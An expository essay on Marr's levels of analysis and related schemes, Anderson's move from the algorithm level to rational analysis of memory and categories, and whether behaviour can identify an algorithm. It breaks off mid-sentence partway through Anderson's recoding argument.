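# Function or implementation: which description of a system explains it, from Marr and Anderson to neural network interpretability

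## What are Marr's levels, and what does it mean to privilege one?

One can describe a computing system, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a trained neural network, in at least three ways. A functional description states which output the system produces for each input and what that mapping is for. An algorithmic description states how the system represents information and what steps it takes to get from input to output. A description of the implementation covers the parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons, transistors or cogs. For more than four decades, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about which of these descriptions explains the system, and about whether the algorithmic one describes anything real.

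The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the three levels. In the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that brain researchers were trying to explain seeing by neurons alone, and that artificial intelligence researchers had for too long treated a program that performs a task as a theory of that task. He thought both groups had left out an analysis of the task itself.

### The cash register

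Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which he named computational theory, the investigator asks what the device does and why. The cash register adds. Addition maps a pair of numbers to a single number, and its properties don't depend on how the numbers are written: order and grouping don't affect the result, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that sums with it to zero.

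Marr explains why a cash register should add by starting from what shoppers expect. They expect that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order in which goods reach the cashier does not change the bill. They also expect two piles paid for separately to cost the same as one, and an item bought and then returned to cost nothing. Addition has all four properties, and Marr concluded that they define it as the right operation for the register. Adding on a clock face has them too, however, so they do not single out ordinary addition. A shop also needs totals that never wrap round to zero. Even with this correction, the investigator can still derive the computation from the demands of the task before opening the machine.

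The middle level, representation and algorithm, describes how the system carries out its computation. A cash register might represent numbers as Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying a digit whenever a column exceeds nine. The choice of representation affects which properties of a number are easy to see. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. The bottom level, hardware implementation, describes how the representation and algorithm are physically realized. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

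The philosophers William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir say in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (2015) that commentators have often passed over the "why" at the top level. They illustrate it with the neural integrator, a brainstem network that converts signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position. The network computes integration in the mathematical sense, accumulating velocity over time. It computes integration rather than multiplication or factorisation because of a fact about the eye it controls, not about the network itself. The actual eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so a network that factorised numbers would not move the eyes to the right place.

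### Loose coupling, and the case for starting at the top

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware influences the choice of algorithm. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, because biological wiring grows easily and in three dimensions, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as gates. Parallel algorithms therefore suit the brain better than the computer. But a wide choice remains at each level. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr had counted four levels, with an extra one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and had called them "nearly independent". The problem determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm has to suit both the problem and the hardware.

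If the levels are only loosely coupled, some phenomena will be explained at one level and not at the others. Marr assigned afterimages, such as the one you see after staring at a light bulb, mainly to the physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that didn't mention that the drawing fits two solid shapes equally well.

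Different kinds of evidence also bear on different levels. Anatomy bears on the hardware. Psychophysics, the measurement of how perception varies with the stimulus, bears more directly on the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways when they reach their limits or have too little information. In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain recovers depth from the images in the two eyes. Psychophysical evidence persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they replaced the algorithm without changing their account of the task.

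Marr granted that algorithms and mechanisms are easier to study by experiment, but he put the top level first because he thought the computations behind perception depend more on the problem to be solved than on the hardware that solves it. He drew a comparison with bird flight, which nobody can understand by studying only feathers; one needs aerodynamics to make sense of the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings. He also gave the example of the retina. The wiring of its output cells can explain how they respond, but one needs some of the mathematics of filtering to explain why each responds to a circular patch of the visual field, with one region that excites it and another that inhibits it.

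A clear account of the task can still be wrong about the system. One early model addressed how vision separates the reflectance of a surface from uneven lighting. Lighting usually changes gradually across a scene and reflectance changes sharply at edges, so a filter that removes gradual changes will leave the reflectance. Marr had suggested how neurons in the retina might do this. By 1982 he no longer believed the analysis was correct for colour vision or for the retina, and he kept it only as an example of the right style of analysis.

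### Adding modulo 12 in three ways

It is easier to see what the levels share and how they differ in addition modulo 12 than in vision. This is addition on a clock face, where 0 follows 11, so 9 plus 5 gives 2. Each of the two inputs is a whole number from 0 to 11, which makes 144 possible additions. Three different devices can each perform all of them.

- A table device stores all 144 answers. Given 9 and 5, it goes to row 9 and column 5 and reads off 2.
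- A counting device starts at 9 and steps up by one, five times: 10, 11, 0, 1, 2.
- A clock-hand device represents each number as an angle, at 30 degrees to the hour. It sets the hand at 270 degrees for 9, turns it on by 150 degrees for 5, and reads the result. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn and 60 degrees more, which is 2.

All three have the same functional description. Suppose their purpose is to tell what hour it will be after a given wait. Waiting no time leaves the hour unchanged. Waiting one hour moves it to the next, with zero after eleven, and waiting three hours and then four is the same as waiting seven. Rules like these determine all 144 answers without mentioning tables, steps or angles. The devices are weakly equivalent, meaning they compute the same function, but not strongly equivalent, which would require them to use the same algorithm.

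The three devices differ in their timing and their errors. The table device takes equally long over every sum. The counting device takes as many steps as the second number, so it needs nine steps for 2 plus 9 but only two for 9 plus 2, though the answer is the same. A clock hand that turns at a steady speed shows the same pattern, so timing the devices would distinguish the table from the other two but not easily separate those two. Errors distinguish all three. One smudged entry in the table makes one sum wrong, by any amount, and does not affect the other 143. A counter that occasionally misses a step gives answers that are too low, more often when the second number is large. A clock hand that has slipped forward by 10 degrees still gives the right answers, because the nearest hour is still the correct one, but a slip of 20 degrees makes every answer wrong by an hour.

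Each algorithm in turn has many implementations. The table may be ink on a card or charges in a memory chip, and someone can count on fingers or with a ratchet. Even the clock hand need not be a hand. A computer can store its position as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle, and obtain the new position from the ordinary trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

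sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Nothing in that computer turns, yet it still represents the numbers as angles, and the step it performs is still a rotation.

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan describes a physical object as an adder if its physical states can be mapped to numbers in the right way. Whenever the object goes into the state mapped to *n* and then the state mapped to *m*, this must cause it to go into the state mapped to their sum. For the clock hand, the states are positions and the sum is modulo 12. The functional description therefore includes a decision about which physical states stand for which numbers.

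### Other names for the levels

The computer scientist Allen Newell, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn and the psychologist John R. Anderson each proposed a scheme like Marr's at about the same time. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) matches their levels to Marr's. *Marr's Three Levels*, a critical essay by the philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991), gives Pylyshyn's terms. Anderson set out his scheme in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990).

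| Subject of the description | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system computes, and why | computational theory | knowledge level | semantic (or intentional) level | rational level |
| The representations and steps | representation and algorithm | symbol (or program) level | symbolic (or syntactic) level | algorithm level |
| The physical parts | hardware implementation | device level, with circuit and logic levels above it | biological (or physical) level | biological level |

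Newell's and Anderson's levels match Marr's only roughly. Anderson's "implementation" is especially easy to misread, because in 1987 he used the word for whatever fixes the speed and reliability of the steps, while Marr used it for hardware. At the top, Newell's knowledge level describes an agent only by what it knows and wants, and predicts that it will choose actions it knows will lead to its goals. Anderson's top level, the rational level, is where he applies rational analysis, his method of predicting behaviour from a system's goals and environment with minimal assumptions about its mechanism. Neither is quite the same as Marr's top level, which is a theory of a mapping and its purpose.

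The schemes also differ in what a level is. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, started with the layers that computer engineers work with, from electronic devices up through circuits and logic to programs. Engineers can define each layer either on its own or in terms of systems at the layer below. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, which are distinct kinds of inquiry into the same mechanism and have nothing to do with the size of its parts.

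In McClamrock's view, Marr and Pylyshyn both conflated grain with role. Grain is how finely an investigator divides an operation into smaller operations, which can be done any number of times. Role concerns whether the investigator describes a part by its own local properties or by what it contributes to the whole. The counting device shows why the number of grains need not be fixed in advance. Something has to carry out its basic step, "go up by one", including the jump from 11 back to 0, and a table of twelve entries would do it. The device then counts at one grain and looks up entries in a table at the next grain down. On McClamrock's revision, how many such algorithmic layers a system has is an empirical matter, and one can ask Marr's questions about algorithm, purpose and implementation at each layer separately.

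### Two meanings of "functional"

Writers use the word "functional" for different rows of that table. Varma uses "functional specification" for Marr's top level. Pylyshyn, in the passage that McClamrock quotes, says that his own middle level is sometimes called "functional". A writer who says that "the functional level" explains a system may therefore mean either the top level or the middle one.

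In one sense, a system's function is its input-output mapping and the purpose of that mapping. A functional description states this function, and the three modulo-12 devices share it. In the other sense, a functional account describes the pattern of internal states and the causal role each one plays. This pattern is called functional organisation, and the devices differ in it. Part of the counter keeps track of how many steps remain, whereas no part of the table device does. McClamrock gives the example of an air valve in a car's carburettor, whose role depends on its place among the other parts. The same valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them.

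Functional organisation still leaves out most of the physical detail. Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from molecular biology in which two elements inhibit each other. Biologists found this arrangement in gene-regulating networks, and modelling showed that it works as a switch over a broad range of conditions. The switch needs a strong input to turn on, and it stays on until the input falls well below that strength. The diagram of the arrangement does not specify which molecules the two elements are.

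Checking all 144 sums shows that two devices share a mapping, but not whether they share an organisation. That second functional claim needs other evidence, such as timings, errors or an inspection of the devices' internals.

### Three senses of "privilege"

Privileging a level means giving it some kind of precedence, and participants in the dispute have meant at least three things by it.

The most modest way to privilege a level is to study it first. Marr's main argument for the top level is that an investigator will understand an algorithm more readily after understanding the problem it solves. Researchers who model the mind as a statistical reasoner call this a "function-first" strategy. Bechtel and Shagrir report these researchers' example of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols, where one is much more likely to work out the algorithm after realising that the calculator adds than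 the other way round. The strategy depends on having a good way to discover what the system does. Marr looked for clues in the environment, but Bechtel and Shagrir consider him too optimistic about how plainly the environment supplies them.

A stronger claim is that one level gives the better explanation, regardless of which level is studied first. Marr also made this claim, which other writers contest, when he argued that wiring alone cannot explain why retinal cells have the receptive fields they do. The physiologist Horace Barlow had argued the opposite in 1972, holding that a description of what each nerve cell does would be enough to understand how people see. Marr replied that finding a grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, would show that such a cell exists but would not explain why it does.

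The strongest way to privilege a level is to claim that it alone is real and that the others are ways of talking about it. Varma attributes something close to this to "eliminative" reductionists, who regard higher-level theories of the mind as approximate at best and would replace them with theories of neural processing. Newell, by contrast, held that the levels in his hierarchy of computer systems "really exist, as much as anything exists". His reason was that one cannot find a higher level wherever one likes. Anyone can abstract from an object's appearance to its mass, because every object has a mass. But no abstraction turns an arbitrary electronic circuit into a logic-level system, so if a circuit has a logic level, that is a fact about the circuit. This is a good argument against treating all higher descriptions as optional, but it does not settle which algorithm a system runs when several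 descriptions fit.

Marr made no claim of this third kind. Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, place him at one end of a spectrum, where levels are tools of inquiry, and Newell at the other, where levels are features of the world. Marr also wrote that analysing the task does not replace an understanding of neurons or programs. When he discussed Noam Chomsky's grammar, which specifies the structure of a sentence but not how anyone computes it, he concluded that specifying the structure and finding the algorithm are different jobs and that both have to be done.

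One can hold any of these views without the others. A clock repairer may start by asking what a mechanism is for, then explain why it runs slow in the cold using only the properties of its metal. Someone else may doubt that "counting" refers to anything beyond the movements of a ratchet, and still find it easiest to start with the sum. Keeping these senses apart makes Anderson's change of mind about the algorithm level easier to follow.

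### Weights, activations, circuits and ablation

Much of the dispute now concerns artificial neural networks, where a researcher can read and alter every part. A network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit has a number called its activation. To calculate it, the computer multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into this one by the weight on the connecting link, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In a feedforward network, the units sit in layers, and the activations of each layer determine those of the next until the output appears. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input. A circuit is a set of units, with the links among them, whose computation a researcher claims is responsible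 for a particular behaviour. A simple way to test such a claim is ablation, in which the researcher disables the circuit, often by holding its activations at zero or at their average over many inputs, and observes what the network can no longer do. Ablation is one form of intervention, which means setting an internal state to a chosen value and observing what changes. Weights and activations belong to the implementation. A network trained on the 144 sums might get all of them right, and a researcher who could see every weight would still have to work out whether those weights amount to a table, a count or a rotation.

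## What did Anderson claim about the algorithm level, and why did he change his mind?

In 1987 John R. Anderson advised psychologists to study the algorithms that people run in their heads. By 1988 he was arguing that much of the evidence for particular mental mechanisms is evidence about the world people live in. He had spent fifteen years building theories of mental mechanisms, and one of the theories he criticized was his own.

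Those theories are cognitive architectures, sets of fixed mechanisms that are supposed to underlie all of a person's thinking. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, Anderson recounts how each grew out of the one before. HAM (1973) was a theory of memory that stored facts in a network of linked propositions. ACT (1976) added knowledge of how to do things, in the form of production rules, which pair a condition with an action. For example, a rule for addition might say that if the digits in a column add up to more than nine, you write the last digit and carry one. ACT* (1983) added an account of how people acquire such rules and a neurally plausible basis for the whole theory.

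### Steps, speed and reliability

Anderson (1987), in *Methodologies for studying human knowledge*, defined mental algorithms as abstract specifications of the steps that mental procedures take, and used "implementation" to refer to the speed and reliability of those procedures. For example, when a child subtracts 27 from 63 by borrowing, the algorithm covers which column she starts with, when she borrows and what she does with the borrowed ten, while the implementation covers how long each step takes and how often she gets 13 − 7 wrong.

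Anderson argued that the algorithm and implementation levels call for different methods. Experimental psychologists mostly look for regularities within a single task, such as how responses speed up with practice. He thought this method suited only questions about implementation, and that algorithms can be identified only from how performance varies across tasks.

Subtraction illustrates why. Some children borrow correctly, while others always take the smaller digit from the larger. Both groups get faster with practice, so the speed-up does not distinguish them. The problem 68 − 27 does not either, because both groups write 41. But on 63 − 27, the first group writes 36 and the second writes 44.

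Anderson also relied on verbal protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud as they solve a problem. He considered them appropriate only for theories of the algorithm. A child who says "three take away seven, I can't, so I borrow" has reported a step, but not how long it took or how often it fails.

Anderson preferred the algorithm level partly because protocols are a richer source of data than anything available about implementation. He also thought existing methods had little chance of producing further fundamental progress on implementation, and that the important transitions in learning are changes of algorithm. When a child stops taking the smaller digit from the larger in subtraction and begins to borrow, a graph of her speed will not show what she has learned. Anderson therefore recommended experiments that vary how people are taught and compare what they learn. Intelligent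 tutors, computer programs that teach a subject and respond to each student's work, let researchers run controlled experiments of this kind in realistically complex lessons. His own group used them to study high-school mathematics and college programming.

The weak point of this programme is its reliance on what people can report. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on what counts as evidence for a computational model, considers both verbal reports and processing times. It concludes that mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain processes that implement them. If that is right, psychologists can't determine the algorithm without also studying its implementation.

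### The commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with more than a dozen short commentaries, several of which addressed the distinction itself. Alvin Goldman wrote on *Ambiguities in "the algorithmic level"* (1987), and Taylor and Pigeau (1987) asked in their title *What is the algorithmic level?* *Weak versus strong claims about the algorithmic level* (1987) distinguished two strengths of claim about it. Townsend (1987) objected in his title that *Learning is critical, not implementation versus algorithm*. Anderson could agree that learning is critical, since his own case for the algorithm level rested partly on it.

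*Many levels* (1987) is subtitled "More than one is algorithmic". McClamrock's point about grain applies to Anderson's distinction too. The borrowing procedure for subtraction treats 13 − 7 as a single step, but a child who works it out on her fingers takes longer when she has more fingers to count. Part of what looked like implementation is therefore more steps of an algorithm.

Connectionism raised a different difficulty. Connectionists model thought with networks of simple units like those described in the previous section, and one could regard such a network as merely implementing an algorithm written in symbols. Smolensky discussed this issue in *Connectionism and implementation* (1987) and set out his own position in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He proposed that the numbers in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe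 a task, and he held that this hypothesis is incompatible with those behind traditional cognitive models. Anderson's division has no obvious place for such a description. It concerns more than speed and reliability, but nobody could report its steps aloud, so the protocols Anderson valued would not reveal them.

Anderson answered the commentators in *Implementations, algorithms, and more* (1987), but within a year he no longer recommended the algorithm level as the best place to look for explanations.

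### What Marr's argument had left unstated

Anderson read Marr's *Vision* right after sending off the final draft of his 1983 book on ACT*. He found its advice to start from the problem compelling and often reread the passage, but he could not see how to apply it to memory or reasoning. He still thought the algorithm level was the fundamental one for human cognition, and information-processing psychology had worked at that level for thirty years.

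Anderson later decided that he had missed an assumption about adaptation. An investigator can learn about vision by studying a problem only if vision is a solution to that problem, the problem has a largely unique solution, and something has forced the visual system to adopt it. Depth perception seems to meet these conditions. Two flat images usually have one best interpretation as a solid scene, and an animal that found it would be better off. Once Anderson had made the assumption explicit, he could ask whether problems of memory and reasoning also have best solutions, and whether people are adapted to reach them.

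Anderson had also grown dissatisfied with explanations based on mechanisms. In 1990 he complained that psychologists drew their mechanisms from "an infinite grab bag" and justified them only by their fit to one class of experiments. The mechanisms had become so complex that theorists had to simulate them and then puzzle over the simulation's behaviour much as they puzzled over people's. He had a different problem with his own theory, ACT*, which he had promised in 1983 to apply widely until he broke it. He tried for several years, and even built a replacement called PUPS, but reported that he had failed to overturn the old theory.

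Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, put the new approach in the form of a principle: the cognitive system always works to optimise how well behaviour is adapted. He declined to derive this principle from evolution, because evolution often fails to optimise. He treated it as an empirical hypothesis and proposed to judge it by the predictions of the theories built on it. Building one takes six steps:

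1. State precisely what the cognitive system's goals are.
2. Construct a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted, which is almost certainly less structured than a laboratory task.
3. Make the minimal assumptions about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal given the first three steps.
5. Compare that behaviour with published experiments.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and repeat.

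The theory lies in the first three steps, which Anderson called the framing of the problem. He saw it as an advantage that most of this framing concerns things outside the head, which other people can check. Researchers can measure how often people need an old fact again, but they can't measure a hidden store of production rules in the same way. But the sixth step also lets the theorist adjust the framing until it fits, which critics of optimality explanations have emphasized.

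### Memory as a retrieval problem

Anderson compared human memory with a library's search system. People who call memory slow and unreliable, and so a poor candidate for an optimal system, are usually comparing it with a computer's. In Anderson's comparison, the files are memories, and the index terms are the concepts that make them up. If you saw the baseball player Willie Stargell hit a home run at Three Rivers Stadium, your memory of it might be indexed under his name, "home run" and the stadium. A query is whatever cue the environment supplies, such as a friend's mention of the stadium.

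No query fully determines which file the user wants. The best a retrieval system can do is to assign each file a probability that it is the wanted one, and Anderson writes this probability, for a memory A, as P(A). He calls it the need probability. The system also faces two costs. Retrieving a memory that turns out to be useless costs C<sub>P</sub>, while failing to retrieve one that was needed costs C<sub>R</sub>, presumably much more in most cases. The optimal policy is to consider memories in descending order of need probability and to stop when

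P(A) × C<sub>R</sub> < (1 − P(A)) × C<sub>P</sub>

The left side is the expected cost of ignoring the next memory, and the right side is the expected cost of retrieving it when it isn't needed. (The sentence that introduces this formula in the 1988 paper states the comparison backwards.) Suppose missing a needed memory is 19 times as costly as a useless retrieval, and the next two candidates have need probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03. For the first, the two sides are 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 and 0.94, so the search continues. For the second, they are 0.57 and 0.97, so the search stops. With these costs, the threshold is a need probability of 0.05.

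The system must then estimate P(A), and Anderson proposed that it combines two kinds of evidence: how often and how recently the memory has been useful, and which cues are present now. Bayes' rule gives a simple form for this in terms of odds, the probability that the memory is needed divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds given history and cues = odds given history × the product, over all cues *i*, of P(*i* | A) / P(*i* | not A)

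Each ratio compares how likely a cue is when the memory is needed with how likely it is when the memory is not needed. If history alone gives odds of 1 to 99, and the two cues present have ratios of 20 and 5, multiplying by both raises the odds to 100 to 99, or roughly even. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues are independent. Anderson used this approximation to estimate what a rational system would do, without claiming that cues are independent or that people treat them as if they were.

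The model makes a few assumptions about mechanism. It specifies a sequence of steps, considering candidates one after another and stopping at a threshold. It also includes a penalty for useless retrievals, which Anderson acknowledged and described as the only computational cost in the analysis.

### Practice and forgetting

Anderson used the model against what he called signature phenomena, taking one from each of three architectures. A signature phenomenon is an experimental result that an architecture's supporters regard as an especially clear sign of its mechanisms and think other architectures struggle to explain.

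The first architecture was Soar, developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, and the result was the power law of learning. If you plot the logarithm of response time against the logarithm of the amount of practice, you get a straight line. A person might take eight seconds on the tenth trial, four on the hundredth and two on the thousandth. Soar explains the law by chunking, which replaces a series of production rules with one rule that has the same effect. Each new chunk saves time in proportion to the number of rules it eliminates, and chunks form at a constant rate. But the number of possible chunks grows exponentially with their size, so it takes more and more experience to encounter all the large ones, and learning slows down.

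Anderson's rival explanation starts with how past use predicts future need. The direct way to measure this would be to follow people around and note when they use each fact, which he considered nearly impossible. Researchers had, however, collected such statistics for library loans and for computer files, and the two sets looked much alike. Quentin Burrell had modelled library loans with three assumptions. Books vary in how desirable they are, following what statisticians call a gamma distribution. Their desirability declines with age. Borrowings occur at random, at a rate set by the book's current desirability. A book borrowed *n* times since it arrived *t* weeks ago then has an expected current rate of borrowing of

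r(t) × (v + n) / (b + M(t))

Here *v* and *b* describe the spread of desirability across the collection, r(t) is the fraction of its original desirability that a book retains at age *t*, and M(t) is the sum of that fraction over the weeks so far. Over a short period, this rate is close to the need probability. For example, suppose *v* is 1, *b* is 10 weeks, and books keep their original desirability, so r(t) is 1 and M(t) equals *t*. A 40-week-old book with four loans then has an expected rate of 5/50, or one loan every ten weeks. With nine loans, the rate doubles to 10/50. For a 90-week-old book with four loans, it is 5/100.

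Need probability thus rises linearly with the number of uses, and a straight line that starts at or near zero is a power function. Anderson argued that the relationship remains a power function under any plausible conversion of need probability into response time, and that the decline in need probability with age also predicts forgetting quite accurately.

The derivation has two gaps. First, it bases its description of human life on libraries, assuming that all retrieval systems share the same pattern. Second, it does not determine the steepness of the learning curve, which depends on how need probability is converted into response time. If time is inversely proportional to the square root of need probability, four times as much practice halves the time, but a different conversion would give a different curve. The environment explains the general shape of the law, but the exponent must depend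 on some fact about the person.

### The fan effect

The second signature phenomenon came from ACT*. In a typical experiment, people memorise sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later have to recognise them. They take longer when they have learned more facts about the lawyer. The number of facts attached to a concept is its fan, and the slowdown is called the fan effect.

ACT* explains it with spreading activation. Reading the sentence activates the concepts in it, and activation spreads along links from each concept to the facts that contain it. A concept can send out only a fixed amount of activation, so the more links it has, the less reaches any one fact, and the more slowly the person recognises that fact.

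The rational analysis needs only the cue ratios in the odds formula. Any single memory is very unlikely to be the one needed at a given moment, and if this remains true when the cue is present, the ratio for a cue *i* simplifies to

P(*i* | A) / P(*i* | not A) ≈ P(A | *i*) / P(A)

The experimenter keeps P(A) the same for all the sentences, so only P(A | *i*), the probability that the fact is needed given the cue, varies. If each of the *n* facts about the lawyer is equally likely to come up, this probability is 1/*n*, so it falls from 1/2 with two facts to 1/4 with four. The effects of separate cues multiply. If someone has learned two facts about the lawyer and three about the park, the sentence that joins them gets 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the boost it would get if each concept had only one fact.

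The approximation is rough for such small numbers. Without it, the two-fact ratio is twice as large, the four-fact ratio is a third larger, and the formula fails when there is only one fact, because the cue makes that fact certain. A larger fan still means a weaker cue. Anderson said his claims did not depend on the approximation.

In most experiments fan and probability go together, so the results cannot show whether people are limited by a fixed supply of activation or are sensibly estimating which facts will be needed. Anderson had separated the two in a 1976 experiment by varying how often he tested different facts about the same concept. For example, people might learn four facts about a lawyer, with one appearing in 70 per cent of the tests and the others in 10 per cent each. All four facts have the same fan, so if activation is divided equally, people should recognise them equally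 fast. If probability matters, they should recognise the frequently tested fact faster. Anderson reported that the experiment showed conclusively that probability matters and fan does not.

This is the best evidence in the 1988 paper, because it tests two accounts where their predictions differ. It does not rule out spreading activation, though. A theorist can let well-used links carry a larger share of the activation, and the mechanism will then follow the probabilities. Anderson allowed that spreading activation might be how the mind computes the correlation between cues and needs. But a theorist who adjusts the links this way copies the statistics of the environment into the mechanism, and on Anderson's view those statistics were already the explanation.

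### Categories

The third architecture was parallel distributed processing, or PDP, the connectionist approach of David Rumelhart and James McClelland. A PDP network learns by changing the strengths of many connections, without keeping a separate record of each experience, so it naturally extracts what the members of a group have in common. Its developers demonstrated this with two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks.

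Anderson proposed that people form categories to make predictions. If you know that an animal is a Labrador, you can predict many of its features. He rejected the idea that people learn categories mainly to use the same labels as everyone else, since people also form categories when nobody supplies labels. Categories allow prediction because of how the world is arranged. Species do not interbreed, so animals fall into separate groups that share a genetic code, and each group has its features with certain probabilities. Most Labradors are black and have four legs, but neither feature is universal.

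Anderson used these assumptions to derive a Bayesian procedure for assigning objects to categories. He reported that it fitted a classic set of experimental results by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer better than their own model did, with one adjustable parameter instead of many. It also explained why people respond both to the average of a category and to particular examples they remember. The procedure can predict more about the objects in a diverse category by splitting it into clusters, and a remembered example then lies close to one of them.

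### Architectures as notations

Anderson claimed that in all three cases, assumptions about goals and the environment had predicted the result at least as accurately as the original mechanism. Any architecture that can produce the optimal behaviour will therefore also produce the signature phenomenon, so the phenomenon isn't evidence for one architecture over another. A theorist who wants to know why it occurs should look at the environment.

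Anderson was not sure what else followed, but he guessed that architectures are "notations" for writing down solutions to problems that the environment poses. On this view, for any framing of a problem, a theorist can configure any sufficiently powerful architecture to compute the optimal behaviour. Theorists should therefore choose among architectures by how easy they are to work with. Anderson wrote that "empirical veracity is reserved for theories", and by the theory he meant the framing of the problem.

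The guess goes further than the evidence. Anderson repeatedly allowed that chunking, spreading activation or a PDP network might be a mechanism the mind really uses. If the mind does use chunking, the claim that it does is true, whereas a notation is neither true nor false. His three cases support only the narrower claim that these results cannot identify the mechanism. He had already argued in 1978 that models with different representations can mimic each other's behaviour if their processes compensate for the difference. The first chapter of the 1990 book has a section on the "lack of identifiability at the implementation level" and an appendix on response times.

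Anderson's change of mind was therefore narrower than it looks. The power law and the fan effect both concern speed. In 1987 he had assigned speed to the implementation level, and he already doubted that psychologists could make much more progress there. He later gave up the view that the algorithm level was the best alternative. He turned to goals and environment instead, because he thought that assumptions about them gave a deeper explanation and did not have the same identifiability problem.

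This argument is weaker against the evidence he had recommended in 1987 than against the signature phenomena. A rational analysis of subtraction predicts that a child will write 36 for 63 − 27. It does not readily explain why a child would write 44, but the rule "take the smaller digit from the larger" does. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) make a related point about chess. When a player makes the correct moves in an endgame, the demands of the task and the goal of winning may be enough to explain them. Any behaviour they don't explain is then a clue to the player's psychology. On this view, rational analysis helps the search for mechanisms by showing which parts of behaviour need a mechanism to explain them.

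### Back to an architecture

Other researchers extended rational analysis to new areas. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford applied it to experiments on reasoning. They argued that, under rational analysis, psychologists must radically reinterpret results they usually take as evidence of irrationality.

Anderson went back to building architectures. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) presented ACT-R, a successor to ACT* that again combines production rules with a store of facts. ACT-R incorporates the earlier analysis. Activation selects the facts and rules that suit the present context and is tuned to the statistics of the environment, so this quantity in the mechanism now has the role that need probability had in the 1988 model.

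By the 2000s Anderson was defending the algorithm level against connectionists. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere (2004) graded ACT-R and classical connectionism on twelve criteria drawn from Newell's work, including flexible behaviour and real-time performance. They traced some of connectionism's weaknesses to connectionists' failure to acknowledge a symbolic level of thought. This criticism treats the symbolic level as a real part of the mind, which makes little sense if production rules are only a convenient way to describe what the environment requires.

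## Can behaviour alone show which algorithm a system runs?

Psychologists' evidence for mental mechanisms has mostly been behaviour, meaning the answers people give and the time they take. An algorithm is identifiable from behaviour if this evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives. In 1978, ten years before his first paper on rational analysis, Anderson argued that behaviour often cannot do this and offered a proof.

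### Same answers, different steps

The philosopher David Buller discusses a simple case in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. A computer prints 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when someone types in those numbers, and an observer might guess that it repeats its input. Then it prints 126 for 6. One formula that fits all six answers is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

This formula predicts 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8, and the computer prints both. More matching answers would support the formula, but no finite list can prove it correct unless the list covers every possible input, as it can with the 144 sums on the clock face.

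Knowing the right formula is not enough to tell how the computer works. In an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, the programmer might explain that the program ends by adding 2n − n rather than n. The two programs are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input, and Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of what happens between input and output, since the computer doubles n and then subtracts in only one of them.

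Buller treats a person's characteristic mistakes as part of the input-output mapping. If a child writes 44 for 63 − 27, a theory that predicts 36 is wrong about that child, but we can't use the mistake to choose between two theories that both predict 44.

Response times alone can't settle which device is which. The counting device slows down as the second number grows and the table device does not, but a builder can add a timer to the table device to remove this difference. If each count takes 50 milliseconds (ms), the timer delays the table device's answer by 50 ms for each unit of the second number. The builder can also match any fixed delay, so that the two devices agree on every answer and every response time. An observer who can't open them can then reject the table only by assuming that the device has no unnecessary delay.

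### Pictures or propositions

Anderson's proof came out of a debate about mental imagery. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) considered two accounts of what people store when they visualise something. On one account, they store something like a picture, a spatial array of light and dark points. On the other, they store propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. An English sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition. Anderson had defended the propositional account, but he now argued that neither side had a decisive case.

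Allan Paivio asked people which of two things is larger, such as a lamp or a zebra. They answered faster when the sizes differed more, and the same was true when they saw pictures of the two things. Paivio took this as evidence for a picture-like code. Anderson replied that a proposition can include a size, and that a process comparing two sizes might well take longer when they are close. Neither a picture-like code nor a proposition predicts the effect without an assumption about the process that uses it. Anderson concluded that experiments always test a representation and a process together.

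### The recoding argument

Anderson divided any theory of this kind into three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns an internal state into a response. The system's response to a stimulus S is then D(T(E(S))).

Now take any one-to-one recoding *f*, which gives each internal state a new code and never gives two states the same one. Write f⁻¹ for the reverse recoding, and write ∘ between two processes to mean that the one on the right happens first. A rival theory can use these processes:

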